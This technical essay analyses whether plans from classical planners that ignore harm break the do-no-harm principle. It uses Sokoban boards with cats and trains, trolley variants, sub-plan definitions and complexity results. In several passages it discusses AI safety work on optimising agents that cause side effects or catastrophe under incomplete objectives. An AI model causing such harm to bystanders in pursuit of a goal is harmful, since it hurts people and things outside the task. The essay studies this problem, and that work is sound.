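# Do-no-harm and plans from classical planners that ignore harm

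## What does a classical planner know about harm?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a wanted one. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, list the usual assumptions of classical planning, a restricted form of automated planning: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, nothing except the agent changes the world, and every action has fully predictable effects. In an early complaint about what such planners leave out, they describe a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without a backup. The plan reaches its goal, but whether it is morally acceptable is a separate question for machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into software and robots.

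The puzzle game Sokoban gives a small example. A player walks around a grid of squares and pushes crates onto marked targets. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student report from the University of Freiburg, added a cat to the game. The cat dies if the player steps onto its square or pushes a crate there. Here is a board in that spirit, much smaller than Benninger's:

```
a1 player   a2 cat     a3 empty   a4 crate   a5 target
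b1 empty    b2 empty   b3 empty
```

The player can walk along the top row, over the cat, and push the crate onto the target. That takes two moves and a push. Going around through the bottom row takes four moves and a push, and the cat survives.

To give this puzzle to a program, somebody has to write it as a planning task, which has four parts. State variables describe what can change: the player's square, the crate's square, and whether the cat is alive or dead. A fact is one variable with one value, such as "cat = dead", and a state gives every variable a value. Actions have preconditions and effects. The precondition for moving right from a1 is that the player is on a1, and the effects are that the player is on a2 and the cat is dead. The remaining parts are the initial state and the goal condition, here "crate = a5". A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can execute from the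 initial state to reach a state where the goal holds. Each action also has a cost. On this board every action costs 1, so the route over the cat costs 3 and the detour costs 5.

### How A* ranks states

A classical planner finds plans by search. It takes the initial state and generates every state that a single action can produce from it, a step that planning researchers call an expansion. Then it picks one of the generated states, expands that one, and continues until it picks a state in which the goal holds. The order of picking makes most of the difference between a fast planner and a hopeless one. A*, a search algorithm from 1968, always picks the state *n* with the lowest value of

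f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the total cost of the actions that led to the state, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost, produced by a rule called the heuristic. If the heuristic never overestimates, A* returns a plan with the lowest possible cost.

For the small board, a reasonable heuristic counts the steps the player still needs to get behind the crate, plus one for the push. These are the states that decide the search:

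| State | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: player on a1, cat alive | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Player on a2, cat dead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player on b1, cat alive | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Player on a3, cat dead | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Crate on target, cat dead | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A* expands the start and gets two successors, with f-values of 3 and 5. It next picks the state with f = 3, in which the cat is dead, and every later state along the top row also has f = 3. After three expansions it has the plan. The state in which the player stands on b1 and the cat is alive stays in the queue, unexpanded.

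None of the numbers in the table depends on the cat. The table would be the same if "cat = dead" were renamed "lamp = on", and A* would return the same three actions if the cat were removed from the task. The cat's death could affect the search only by making the goal harder or impossible to reach, for instance if a later action had a living cat as a precondition. Then h might go up, for the same reason that it goes up when a crate is stuck in a corner.

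Benninger's boards also have trains, which do not fit the assumption that only the agent changes the world. A train is an exogenous event, meaning that it runs over certain squares at fixed time steps whatever the agent does. It crashes if a crate is on the track. So that ordinary planners can still read such boards, Benninger wrote the train as an action of cost zero and made it the only action available at that time step. The goal can only be reached after the last train has passed, so a plan cannot end before then. The planner therefore treats a crash like any other effect of an action.

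Modellers usually write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on robot task planning, calls PDDL the de facto standard for classical benchmarks. Benninger modified Fast Downward, a heuristic search planner that reads PDDL. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) reports that the planner won the classical track of the 2004 International Planning Competition.

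### Where moral value would enter

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel start from a planning task with the same four parts, which they note are enough to define how the world can develop. To judge a plan morally, they add a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every fact and to every action of the agent. A negative number marks the fact or action as morally bad.

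One of their examples is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever and diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In their model, *u* assigns −5 to the death of the five, −1 to the death of the one, and 0 to the positions of the lever and tram. The goal is that the five stay alive. Without *u*, this is still a valid planning task, and pulling the lever still solves it in one action, but the task no longer represents the one person's death as any worse than a change in the lever's position.

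An ordinary planner is given no value for the cat's death. Setting u(cat = dead) = −1 would be enough. The planner could then check whether the cat would still have died if the agent had left out some of its actions, which is roughly the test in the do-no-harm principle.

The version of PDDL that Fast Downward reads has no utility function of this kind, so Benninger marked each bad outcome with a yes-or-no symbol inside the task. This is enough for do-no-harm, which depends only on whether a fact is bad and not on how bad it is. In practice, then, an ordinary planner that loads the same file does get the marks, but they don't affect what it returns because neither the goal nor the action costs refer to them.

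### Missing symbols and unused symbols

Harm can be absent from a task in two ways. One is that the task has no symbol for it. Helmert introduces Fast Downward with a task in which three cars and a truck deliver two parcels across two cities. The variables record only where the parcels and vehicles are. If the truck ran over a pedestrian on the highway, the model would record only the truck's arrival. A utility function would not help, because the task contains no fact about the injury that could be given a negative value, so a moral planner would accept the plan just as an ordinary one would.

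The other way a planner can ignore harm is that the relevant symbol exists but appears in neither the goal nor the costs. This happens on the board with the cat and with the deleted files, at least in the notation that Weld and Etzioni go on to use. That notation has a symbol for "this file is on tape", but the order to free disk space did not refer to it. Fixing an unused symbol is comparatively easy because somebody only has to say which facts are bad, whereas fixing a missing one requires revising the model.

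A planner's user should expect one or the other depending on where the model came from. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) observe that people typically design planning models by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects, which they define as any changes that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly ask for.

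In the position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that this will change once programs learn planning models from data. They reason that someone who writes both the model and the goal has thought about each symbol, so the goal tends to cover everything they care about that the model can express. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may never have seen the list of symbols. The list could include a symbol for a broken vase, and a user who sends a robot across the room would not know to rule that out. Untrained users may also expect the planner to infer obvious requirements they left unstated, as a human assistant would.

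The paper lists six situations that lead to underspecified goals, and they do not all fit the division into missing and unused symbols. One is a missing symbol. In several others, a symbol goes unused because the user does not foresee the side effect, does not know the vocabulary, or relies on common sense. The user may also misunderstand what a symbol refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small", and then the goal contains the right word with the wrong meaning. Or the learned model may wrongly show a side effect as impossible. A plan can then cause harm in the world even if the goal explicitly forbids it, because the harm does not occur in the model. Klassen and colleagues mostly set this last problem aside, and no method that judges plans by the model alone can solve it.

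They also see an advantage in a large learned vocabulary, which can expose side effects that its users never thought of. A planner could then try to avoid these effects, most simply by changing as few facts as possible. This only works if the learning program finds a vocabulary rich enough to include such effects, and the paper reports no experiment that tests this. The group had by then tested only hand-made planning domains, with the relevant symbols put in on purpose.

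More recent systems let language models write the planning model. In *SPAR* (2025), which is about aerial robots, a language model generates the symbols and actions from a description, and a classical planner solves the resulting task. It is unclear whether planning models made this way will have the broad vocabularies hoped for in the position paper. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) gives some reason for pessimism. It uses a group of language-model agents to build PDDL tasks, and one agent is instructed to look for missing facts that prevent the planner from finding a solution. A missing fact about a bystander will rarely prevent a solution, so this kind of repair step would tend to leave it missing.

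### What "unmodified" refers to

A* and Fast Downward can avoid harm if the goal or the action costs account for it. If the goal of the small board includes "cat = alive", the top row no longer leads to a goal state. The same program then returns the five-action detour, although it first expands a few states with a dead cat because they still have low heuristic values. Alternatively, the task can keep the original goal and assign a cost of 10 to stepping on the cat. The first state on the top row then has f = 10 + 2 = 12, against 5 for the bottom row, so the search goes round the cat from the start. Neither change alters the planner's code. "Unmodified planner" therefore means a classical planner together with a task that specifies only the goal and the ordinary action costs, with no information about which facts are harmful.

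*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12,279 tasks built around the same distinction. Each task has a basic version, with actions and a goal, and a second version that adds a safety goal and information about which actions are dangerous in which states. In the paper's example, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. In simplified form, the robot can go to the table and leave the knife there in two actions, or put it in a drawer and close the drawer in four. A classical planner that minimises the number of actions would return the two-action plan for the basic version and the four-action plan for the second.

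Zhang and colleagues gave language models the basic version to test whether the models would infer the danger from the description, and sometimes they did. On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best safety result, but nearly one in five of its plans that reached the goal still triggered a danger. A classical planner cannot infer any danger this way, because the names of its symbols carry no meaning for it. Changing "child near table" to "p17" throughout the task would leave the planner with the same problem to solve.

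### The two claims

Benninger's *Moral Planning*, the report of a master's project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, is dated 9 November 2018 and is mostly about a modified version of A* that searches for plans permitted by the do-no-harm principle. In section 4.2, Benninger describes the Sokoban tasks and points out that other classical planners can run them too if they support the right level of PDDL. He writes that such planners ignore morally impermissible outcomes, so their solutions are unlikely to be acceptable under do-no-harm, but that they might still be useful for gauging how much the added moral component affects performance.

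Both claims are made in passing, and the report does not argue for either at length. The one about performance also appears in section 3.6, in similarly cautious words. Both concern tasks with unused symbols, since the cat and the train are already in the model and could be assigned a value. The report does not quantify "unlikely" or specify which tasks it covers. These omissions matter because a planner that ignores harm does not necessarily cause it. If the cat on the small board sat on b2, the optimal plan would still run along the top row, so A* would find a plan that avoids the cat without any information about its value.

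## When does a plan break the do-no-harm principle?

On the small board with the cat, the route along the top row breaks the do-no-harm principle because the cat is dead at the end and would be alive if the player had stayed put. Lindner and colleagues start from this kind of comparison. They say an action causes harm if the harm would not have happened without the action. But a plan usually has several actions, and which of them to leave out is not obvious, so Definition 3 in the 2019 version of their paper considers leaving out every combination of them.

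A sub-plan of a plan π is what results from replacing some of π's actions with the empty action, which does nothing. Replacing all of them gives the empty plan, and replacing none gives π itself. The definition then reads, in slightly simplified wording:

> A plan π is permissible if and only if every harmful fact in its final state also holds in the final state of every sub-plan of π.

If H(π) stands for the set of harmful facts (those with negative utility) that hold at the end of π, the condition is

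H(π) ⊆ H(π′) for every sub-plan π′ of π.

So a plan fails as soon as one of its sub-plans ends without one of its harms.

Leaving out an action can make later actions impossible. For example, a player who omits the step from a1 to a2 cannot then step from a2 to a3. Under the ordinary rules, a sequence with an impossible action has no outcome, so there would be nothing to compare. Lindner and colleagues therefore change the rules for sub-plans so that the agent performs each action if it is possible and otherwise skips it. If the player omits the first step of the top-row plan, the player also skips all the later actions, so the cat lives.

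In the paper's formula, skipping an impossible action leaves the state unchanged, so read literally, an exogenous event due at that step, such as a train running, would not happen either. Benninger replaces the impossible action with the empty action and then lets the train run, which is surely what the comparison needs. Short plans also get empty actions added to the end, up to the time of the last event. Otherwise a plan could look harmless just because it stopped before the train arrived.

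### The trolley task

In the trolley task of Lindner and colleagues, the agent has one action, pulling the lever. The only exogenous event is the tram's advance, which happens at times 1 and 2. The first advance moves the tram onto the track the lever selects, and the second moves it into whoever is on that track. The lever initially points right, towards the five people.

| | With the pull | Without the pull |
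|---|---|---|
| Start | Lever right, everyone alive | Lever right, everyone alive |
| Time 1 | Lever left, tram on left track | Lever right, tram on right track |
| Time 2 | One man dead, five alive | One man alive, five dead |

The plan to pull the lever ends with the harmful fact "man = dead". The man would survive without the pull, so the plan is impermissible. The five deaths that the pull prevents on the right track do not affect the verdict, and neither would five thousand, because the definition covers only harmful facts that hold at the end of the plan being judged.

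The tram takes one track or the other at time 1, so the five survive only if the agent has pulled the lever by then, and in that case the one man dies. Every plan that reaches the goal therefore ends with a harm that doing nothing would avoid, and a moral planner would have to report that there is no permissible solution. Doing nothing is permissible, but it leaves the five to die and so does not achieve the goal. The paper reaches the same conclusion about the footbridge version, where the agent can stop the tram only by pushing a man in front of it.

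### Why leave out every combination?

For a single action, the only possible comparison is between acting and not acting. Lindner and colleagues reject the equivalent test for longer plans, which compares the whole plan with doing nothing, because some plans first remove a harm and then bring it back.

Suppose gas is leaking from an open valve, and a robot closes the valve and later reopens it. This plan is impermissible because the sub-plan in which the robot only closes the valve ends without a leak. Reopening the valve turned a harmless state into a harmful one. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would miss this, because gas would be leaking at the end either way. Weld and Etzioni's older principle would permit the plan, because it accepts harm at the end if that harm was already there at the start.

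### What the principle allows

The definition compares only final states, so it allows harm that the agent repairs before the plan ends. A nursing robot may switch off a patient's oxygen to change the bottle, as long as the oxygen is on again at the end, which seems right. But if the only harmful fact is "visitor = locked in", the robot may also lock a visitor in a room for an hour and then unlock the door. For modellers who want to forbid this, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact, here "visitor has been locked in", that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true, so that the harm is still present in the final state. Benninger found the tolerance of temporary harm unintuitive and suggested that a later version of the principle might drop it.

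The principle also allows unavoidable harm, meaning a harmful fact that holds at the end of every sub-plan. Sub-plans contain only actions from the original plan, so a train crash can count as unavoidable even if the player could easily have prevented it with an action outside the plan.

Doing nothing is always permissible under the do-no-harm principle, because the empty plan's only sub-plan is itself, so there are no actions to remove that would reduce the harm. If the goal comes true without any action, a moral planner can return the empty plan, however much harm happens in the meantime.

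### Two quick tests

Many plans can be checked without searching through combinations. If a plan's final state has no harmful fact, then H(π) is the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the plan passes. The five-action detour around the cat passes for this reason.

A plan fails the empty-plan test if its final state contains a harmful fact that would be absent had the agent done nothing. Such a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, because the empty plan is one of its sub-plans. A single simulation is enough to check this. The route over the cat and the pull of the lever both fail this test.

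If no harmful fact would hold at the end of a task when the agent does nothing, these two tests are enough to tell whether any plan is permissible, so a plan is permissible exactly when it ends without harm. The tests are also enough for any plan with a single action, since its only sub-plans are itself and the empty plan. Benninger's program uses both tests. It accepts a state immediately if no harmful fact holds there, and it simulates the empty plan before the other sub-plans.

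The remaining case is a plan of two or more actions that ends with some harm, all of which would also have occurred if the agent had done nothing. Suppose crate A is on a railway track and crates B and C are beside it. A train will pass at step 4 and crash if any crate is on the track. A robot has to take A to a shed and put B and C on loading spots that are on the track, so it plans to move A off and then move B and C on.

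| Actions the robot performs | Crates on the track | Does the train crash? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | Yes |
| Move A off | None | No |
| Move B on | A, B | Yes |
| Move C on | A, C | Yes |
| Move A off, move B on | B | Yes |
| Move A off, move C on | C | Yes |
| Move B on, move C on | A, B, C | Yes |
| All three | B, C | Yes |

The train crashes at the end of the plan and also if the robot does nothing, so neither quick test settles whether the plan is permissible. Omitting one action at a time would not settle it either. Of the eight sub-plans, only the one in which the robot clears A away and then stops avoids the crash, but that is enough to make the plan impermissible.

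Suppose instead that the robot leaves A where it is and only moves B and C onto the track. The quick tests are again inconclusive, for the same reason, so only the full check distinguishes this plan from the previous one. This plan has four sub-plans, and A stays on the track in all of them, so the train always crashes and the plan is permissible.

The verdicts are also a little odd, because the only helpful action in either plan, clearing A off the track, makes the longer plan impermissible. If the goal does not require moving A, a moral planner can make the plan permissible by leaving the original danger in place.

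### The cost of the full check

A plan with n actions has 2^n sub-plans, because the agent can perform or omit each action. The longest solutions in Benninger's tests have 22 actions, and so 4,194,304 sub-plans. Many of these end in the same state, because omitting one move often makes a series of later actions impossible. Benninger suggests merging sub-plans with identical end states, which could reduce the computation considerably, but leaves this for future research.

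Such savings probably cannot make the check fast for all plans. Lindner and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan is permissible is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Here, "no" means that the plan is impermissible, and the proof consists of one harmful fact and one sub-plan that avoids it. The computer only has to simulate the plan and the sub-plan. For a "yes", no comparably short proof is known in general. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A fast method for all plans would therefore provide fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers have sought without success.

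The hardness proof starts from one of these, called 3SAT. It concerns formulas made of clauses with three terms each, such as

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z).

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Lindner and colleagues translate any such formula into a planning task and a plan. All variables are false at the start, and one harmful fact already holds. The plan then goes through four stages:

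1. For each variable, an action makes it true.
2. For each clause, an action marks the clause as satisfied if at least one of its terms is true at that point.
3. An action reaches the goal and, if every clause has a mark, removes the harm.
4. A final action brings the harm back.

The full plan ends in harm. A sub-plan can avoid this only if it omits the final action and the action before it removes the harm, which requires every clause to be marked. Omitting a first-stage action leaves its variable false, so choosing which of these actions to omit sets each variable to true or false. In the example, the full plan makes x, y and z all true, which leaves the second clause unmarked. If the agent omits the actions for y and z, only x is true and both clauses are marked, so omitting the last action as well avoids the harm. In general, the plan is impermissible exactly when the formula has a solution.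 The goal-reaching action in the printed proof sets the harmful value instead of removing it, which must be a slip, and the argument works once this is corrected.

These plans are more complex versions of the gas valve plan. The harm is present at the start, goes away under the right conditions and returns at the end, so neither quick test can determine whether they break the principle. The theorem concerns the worst case. In practice, how much the check slows down a planner depends on how often such plans come up.

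### How the wording of actions changes the verdict

Benninger discovered that the result of the full check can depend on how the modeller has written the actions. His example is a board with two crates, one of them on a railway track:

```
empty    empty            target
empty    crate on track   crate
player   empty            empty
```

A train passes at step 3. In the plan, the player walks two squares to the right and pushes the right-hand crate up onto the target. The other crate stays on the track, and the train hits it.

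If the actions are "move right", "move right" and "push up", omitting the first one leaves the player one square short, below the crate on the track. The player then pushes that crate up off the track instead and ends up standing on the track, but on these boards only a crate makes a train crash. This sub-plan avoids the crash, so the original plan is impermissible.

In the standard Sokoban model, however, each action specifies its squares. The second action is "move right from the middle square to the right-hand square". A player who has omitted the first move is not on the middle square, so they skip the second move and, for the same reason, the push. The crash happens in every sub-plan, so the same plan counts as permissible.

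Benninger regards this as an error and rewrote the model so that actions refer only to directions. He also had to merge two actions, pushing a crate onto a target and pushing it onto any other square, because the accidental push does not end on a target. With the new model, his moral planner found a five-action plan that takes the crate off the track and then pushes it onto the target. But Fast Downward's translation step, which converts the PDDL file into its internal form, took 32.9 seconds on this tiny board, up from 0.07 seconds with the old model. He therefore ran his main tests on the old model, which still contains the error. He mentions that the planner could instead recognise equivalent actions while it runs.

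It is debatable whether the rewritten model gives the better verdict here. In this plan, the player never touches the crate on the track, and the train would have hit it even if the player had stood still. Most people would say the player let the crash happen. The plan fails only because a clumsier version would have prevented the crash by luck. Lindner and colleagues describe the distinction between doing harm and allowing it as relevant to their principle, but the definition does not make that distinction in this example. The old model gives the more natural answer, but only because the later actions happen to become impossible.

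This problem doesn't affect the quick tests. The final-state test involves no omissions, and the empty plan has no later actions that could become impossible.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

In a variant of the small board, a train track runs through the cat's square, and a train will kill the cat at step 6 if it is still alive. The player steps on the cat at step 1. The cat is dead at the end of this plan and of all its sub-plans, so the plan is permissible, though few people would accept that the player did no harm.

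Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces a result that another cause would otherwise have produced. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) discusses a case in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not. Bob loses his clubs either way, so a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise shows no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

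Beckers and colleagues solve this with a more permissive test for causes, which lets some variables keep their actual values when another is changed. In the cat example, S is 1 if the player steps on the cat, K is 1 if the train kills it, and D is 1 if the cat ends up dead. The train kills the cat only if the player has not, so K is 1 when S is 0, and K is 0 when S is 1. D is 1 when either S or K is 1. In the actual case, S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. Changing S to 0 changes K to 1, and the cat still dies. But if K is held at 0, changing S to 0 gives D = 0, so the player's step is a cause of the death under this test.

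A cause counts as harm only if the outcome is also worse than the outcome that the cause is compared with and worse than a default utility, which is a benchmark that the modeller chooses. If the default is that the cat is alive, the player harmed the cat.

A modeller can get the same verdict from the do-no-harm principle by splitting "cat = dead" into two harmful facts, "killed by the player" and "killed by the train". The plan then fails the empty-plan test because it ends with a harm that is absent when the player does nothing. But splitting harms can also backfire, as another example from Beckers and colleagues suggests. A self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into the safety fence instead. Bob, the driver, is hurt, but less badly than he would have been in the collision. Suppose a planning task records his condition in one variable with the values "unhurt", "mildly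 hurt" and "badly hurt". The principle then forbids the swerve, because the plan ends with "mildly hurt", a harmful fact that does not hold if the car does nothing and Bob is badly hurt. If the task instead has separate yes-or-no facts for "hurt" and "badly hurt", the swerve is permissible, because the only harm at the end is "hurt", which also holds if the car does nothing.

Beckers and colleagues handle this case by distinguishing harm from strict harm. The swerve harms Bob because it caused an injury, but it does not strictly harm him, because he would have been worse off without it. The manufacturer can use this to justify the swerve. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. When the model includes an alert as a third option, the swerve does strictly harm him. The do-no-harm principle cannot represent his complaint, because the alert was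 not part of the plan, so no sub-plan contains it.

The causal account can also count inaction as harm, for example when a person promises to water a neighbour's plants and then doesn't, whereas doing nothing always passes do-no-harm. Switching to the causal account would not make the check easier in general. Deciding whether something is a cause in this sense is complete for DP, a class that includes both NP and co-NP, and deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard. Beckers and colleagues expect little trouble in practice because they have in mind models with few variables, but planning tasks are often much larger.

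### Later versions of the definition

Benninger worked from the 2018 workshop version of the paper, and the definition he takes from it matches the 2019 definition. A journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, followed in 2020. Its abstract, which Lindner reproduces in *Felix Lindner Publications*, describes much the same work and mentions no change to do-no-harm. This is weak evidence that the definition stayed the same, since an abstract would probably not mention a reworded definition.

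In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) cite the journal version but use a different test, under which a plan causes a harmful fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. They say they tailored the earlier approach to their own purposes, so the difference does not show that the journal version changed the definition.

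Krarup and colleagues' test needs only one pass through the plan and no sub-plans. It also forbids the player from stepping on the doomed cat, because the cat's death is an effect of the step. In the trolley problem, it forbids pulling the lever, but only because they model the man's death as a direct effect of the pull. In the 2019 model, the pull only moves the lever, and the man dies as an effect of the tram's advance. The simpler test would allow the plan in that model, because the tram's advance is not one of the agent's actions.

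## Why would a plan found without regard to harm be likely to break it?

The only reason Benninger gives is that other planners ignore harmful outcomes, which isn't enough, since a planner can ignore the cat and still spare it. The missing step concerns cost. Every permissible plan is a plan, so the permissible plans for a task are a subset of all its plans, and the cheapest member of a subset cannot be cheaper than the cheapest member of the whole set. If c is the lowest cost of any plan and c_perm is the lowest cost of a permissible one, then

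c ≤ c_perm.

An optimal planner always returns a plan with the lowest possible cost, c. If the lowest cost of any permissible plan, c_perm, is higher than c, the returned plan must break the do-no-harm principle. It must also break the principle if a task has plans but no permissible ones, as in the trolley task. If c_perm equals c, at least one lowest-cost plan is permissible, and the planner may or may not return it.

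### Three boards

Here is the small board again, without the player and the cat:

```
a1   a2   a3   a4 crate   a5 target
b1   b2   b3
```

Moving the player and the cat around produces all the possible results. Only the player can hurt the cat here, so a plan is permissible exactly when the cat survives.

| Player starts on | Cat sits on | Cost of cheapest plan | Cost of cheapest plan that spares the cat | Does an optimal planner spare the cat? |
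|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a2 | 3 | 5 | Never |
| b1 | a2 | 4 | 4 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| a1 | b2 | 3 | 3 | Always |

When the player starts on b1, there are three shortest routes to a3, the square behind the crate. They run through a1 and a2, through b2 and a2, and through b2 and b3. The first two kill the cat. A* does not choose among the routes at random, so the risk is not simply two in three. Suppose that among states with equal f it prefers the one with the lowest h, and that it breaks any remaining ties by taking moves up before moves right. The player then goes up to a1 and over the cat. If moves right come before moves up, the player goes along the bottom row and the cat lives. So the cat's survival can depend on the arbitrary order in which the modeller listed the actions.

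An agent need not break ties this way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a mathematical paper about agents with badly specified objectives, assumes an agent that first chooses among the tied outcomes by their position in a fixed list, then chooses a way to reach the chosen outcome. For such an agent, the number of routes that lead over the cat would not matter.

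With the player on a1 and the cat on b2, killing the cat takes at least two extra moves, so an optimal planner never does it. The planner would do equally well if the cat were in a sealed room or if there were no cat.

More generally, if every action has a positive cost, a minimum-cost plan contains no action that the agent could drop and still reach the goal. An optimal planner therefore never adds a harmful action that does nothing for the goal. But if some actions have zero cost, a minimum-cost plan could include an unnecessary one, such as breaking a vase.

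### Shortcuts and repairs

How often an optimal planner is certain to break do-no-harm depends on how often harm saves effort. Harm can save effort by opening a shortcut, for example. For a player who wants to spare the cat, the cat's square is effectively a wall, and adding a wall to a map can lengthen the shortest route or leave it unchanged, but never shorten it.

On the small board, with the player on a1, the cat could be on any of six free squares. On b1, b2 or b3, it is safe from an optimal planner. On a2, it dies because going around it takes two more moves. On a3 or a5, it dies in every plan, because the player has to stand on a3 to push the crate and the crate has to end up on a5. If the cat were placed at random, an optimal planner would break the principle half the time. That proportion would probably be lower on a wider board with more routes of equal length, and higher on a board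 with narrow corridors.

A planner that ignores harm can take a harmful shortcut even if it saves little. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, they expect it to knock over the vase. They argue that an objective about one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to everything else, so an agent that optimises it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

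Amodei and colleagues were thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, but this argument does not depend on learning. It requires that the objective leaves out the vase, that the agent optimises, and that the route through the vase is at least slightly better than the others. An unmodified planner meets the first condition by definition, and an optimal planner meets the second. Whether the third holds depends on the room, so we can use the argument to explain how harm happens but not to estimate how often.

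They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people may have arranged the world to suit themselves and most changes would disturb that arrangement. This argument is less convincing for planning tasks. In Sokoban, most changes to crate positions are neutral, and if a train is about to hit a crate, leaving things as they are is the dangerous option.

*Counterfactual harm* gives an example of how much harm a small advantage can involve. It models the effects of the drug aripiprazole using data from clinical trials, and measures harm by how much worse off patients are than they would have been without the drug. In this model, lowering the dose from the one with the largest average effect can reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. A program that maximises the average effect would still choose the higher dose.

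Harm also saves effort when the agent leaves in place a danger it has created. On one of Benninger's boards, the player has to push a crate onto the railway track to reach another crate, and can prevent a crash by pushing the first crate one square further. The goal does not require this extra push, so it only makes the plan longer.

Klassen and colleagues use a similar example, in which a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. The direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and a pile of wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, which is enough to reopen the way to the tree and the fountain, but its goal does not reward cleaning.

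If actions have positive costs, an optimal planner never includes a repair that does nothing for the goal. It can therefore avoid the damage only if another plan does so at the same total cost. Such a plan is slightly more likely to exist when the damage comes from a shortcut, since a board may have a harmless route of the same length.

### Planners that accept any plan

Many planners stop at a plan that reaches the goal without proving that it has the lowest cost. The cost argument doesn't apply to them, so they may satisfy do-no-harm where an optimal planner is certain to break it, and break it where an optimal planner is certain to satisfy it.

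With the player on a1, the small board has nine plans that take at most five actions and stop once the crate is on the target. One takes three actions. The other eight take five, and some of them go back and forth. An optimal planner would always choose the three-action plan, which kills a cat on a2 but spares a cat on b2. A planner that picked one of the nine plans at random would spare a cat on a2 one time in nine and a cat on b2 five times in nine.

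Real planners follow search rules rather than picking plans at random. One common rule is to always expand the state with the lowest h, ignoring the cost so far. From a1, a planner using this rule steps onto a2, where h is 2, rather than b1, where h is 4. It goes along the top row and behaves just like an optimal planner on both boards. Benninger suspects that a standard heuristic had a similar effect in his tests. When his program rejected a plan that killed the cat, the heuristic still favoured near copies of it, such as the same plan with a pause before the fatal step.

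Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from competence. Under their conditions, an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained controller, which would probably just fall over. Unlike most random behaviour, a planner that accepts any plan still reaches its goal, so the argument does not show that a less thorough planner is safer.

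Their conditions also fit large environments much better than small boards. They assume that somebody who knows nothing about the environment would struggle to do serious damage. That is plausible for another of their examples, a program that maintains a power grid's software, because random changes would be unlikely to get accepted. On the small board, the player can only move right or down from a1, so if the cat is on a2, a random first move kills it half the time.

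### Several hazards at once

Since a single avoidable harm makes a plan impermissible, it is harder to pass when a task contains many things that could go wrong.

As an illustration, suppose a task has ten hazards and a plan passes each with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented. If the hazards are independent, the probability of passing all ten is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

With three hazards, the probability of passing them all would be about 0.51, and with twenty, about 0.01. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.8 probability of passing each hazard. If that were 0.98, a plan would pass all ten about 82% of the time. Since a classical planner usually returns the same plan each time it runs on the same task, these probabilities are best understood as the share of tasks, in a large collection, for which the plan passes.

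Hazards on the same board are often not independent. Suppose ten cats sit in one corridor and the cheapest plan goes through that corridor in 20% of tasks. The planner then kills either all the cats or none, and the probability of sparing all ten is still 0.8. Avoiding one hazard can also mean hitting another. If the player has to take one of two corridors and each has a cat in it, the planner might spare each cat in half of tasks but can never spare both. If nothing is known about how the hazards are related, ten hazards that are each avoided with probability 0.8 could all be avoided with a probability anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

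Regardless of how the hazards are related, if the modeller marks one more fact as harmful, an unmodified planner returns the same plan. The verdict on that plan can only stay the same or change from permissible to impermissible.

### Two theorems about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result that would make harm practically certain if it applied to planners. In their model, a person cares about several quantities and always prefers more of each. For a system that recommends videos or posts, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The quantities compete for limited resources, and a robot is given an objective that includes only some of them.

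If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned quantity must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of these quantities slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned quantity. Roughly, this leaves the person arbitrarily badly off when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one unmentioned quantity can fall far enough.

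Most of these assumptions fail for a classical planner. The theorem assumes continuous quantities and an objective that always rewards more, but a planning goal is either reached or not, and nothing more can be gained once the crate is on the target. The player also doesn't generally use up cats to make progress with crates. On the board with the cat on b2, an optimal planner leaves the cat alive, so the theorem's conclusion does not carry over to classical planners.

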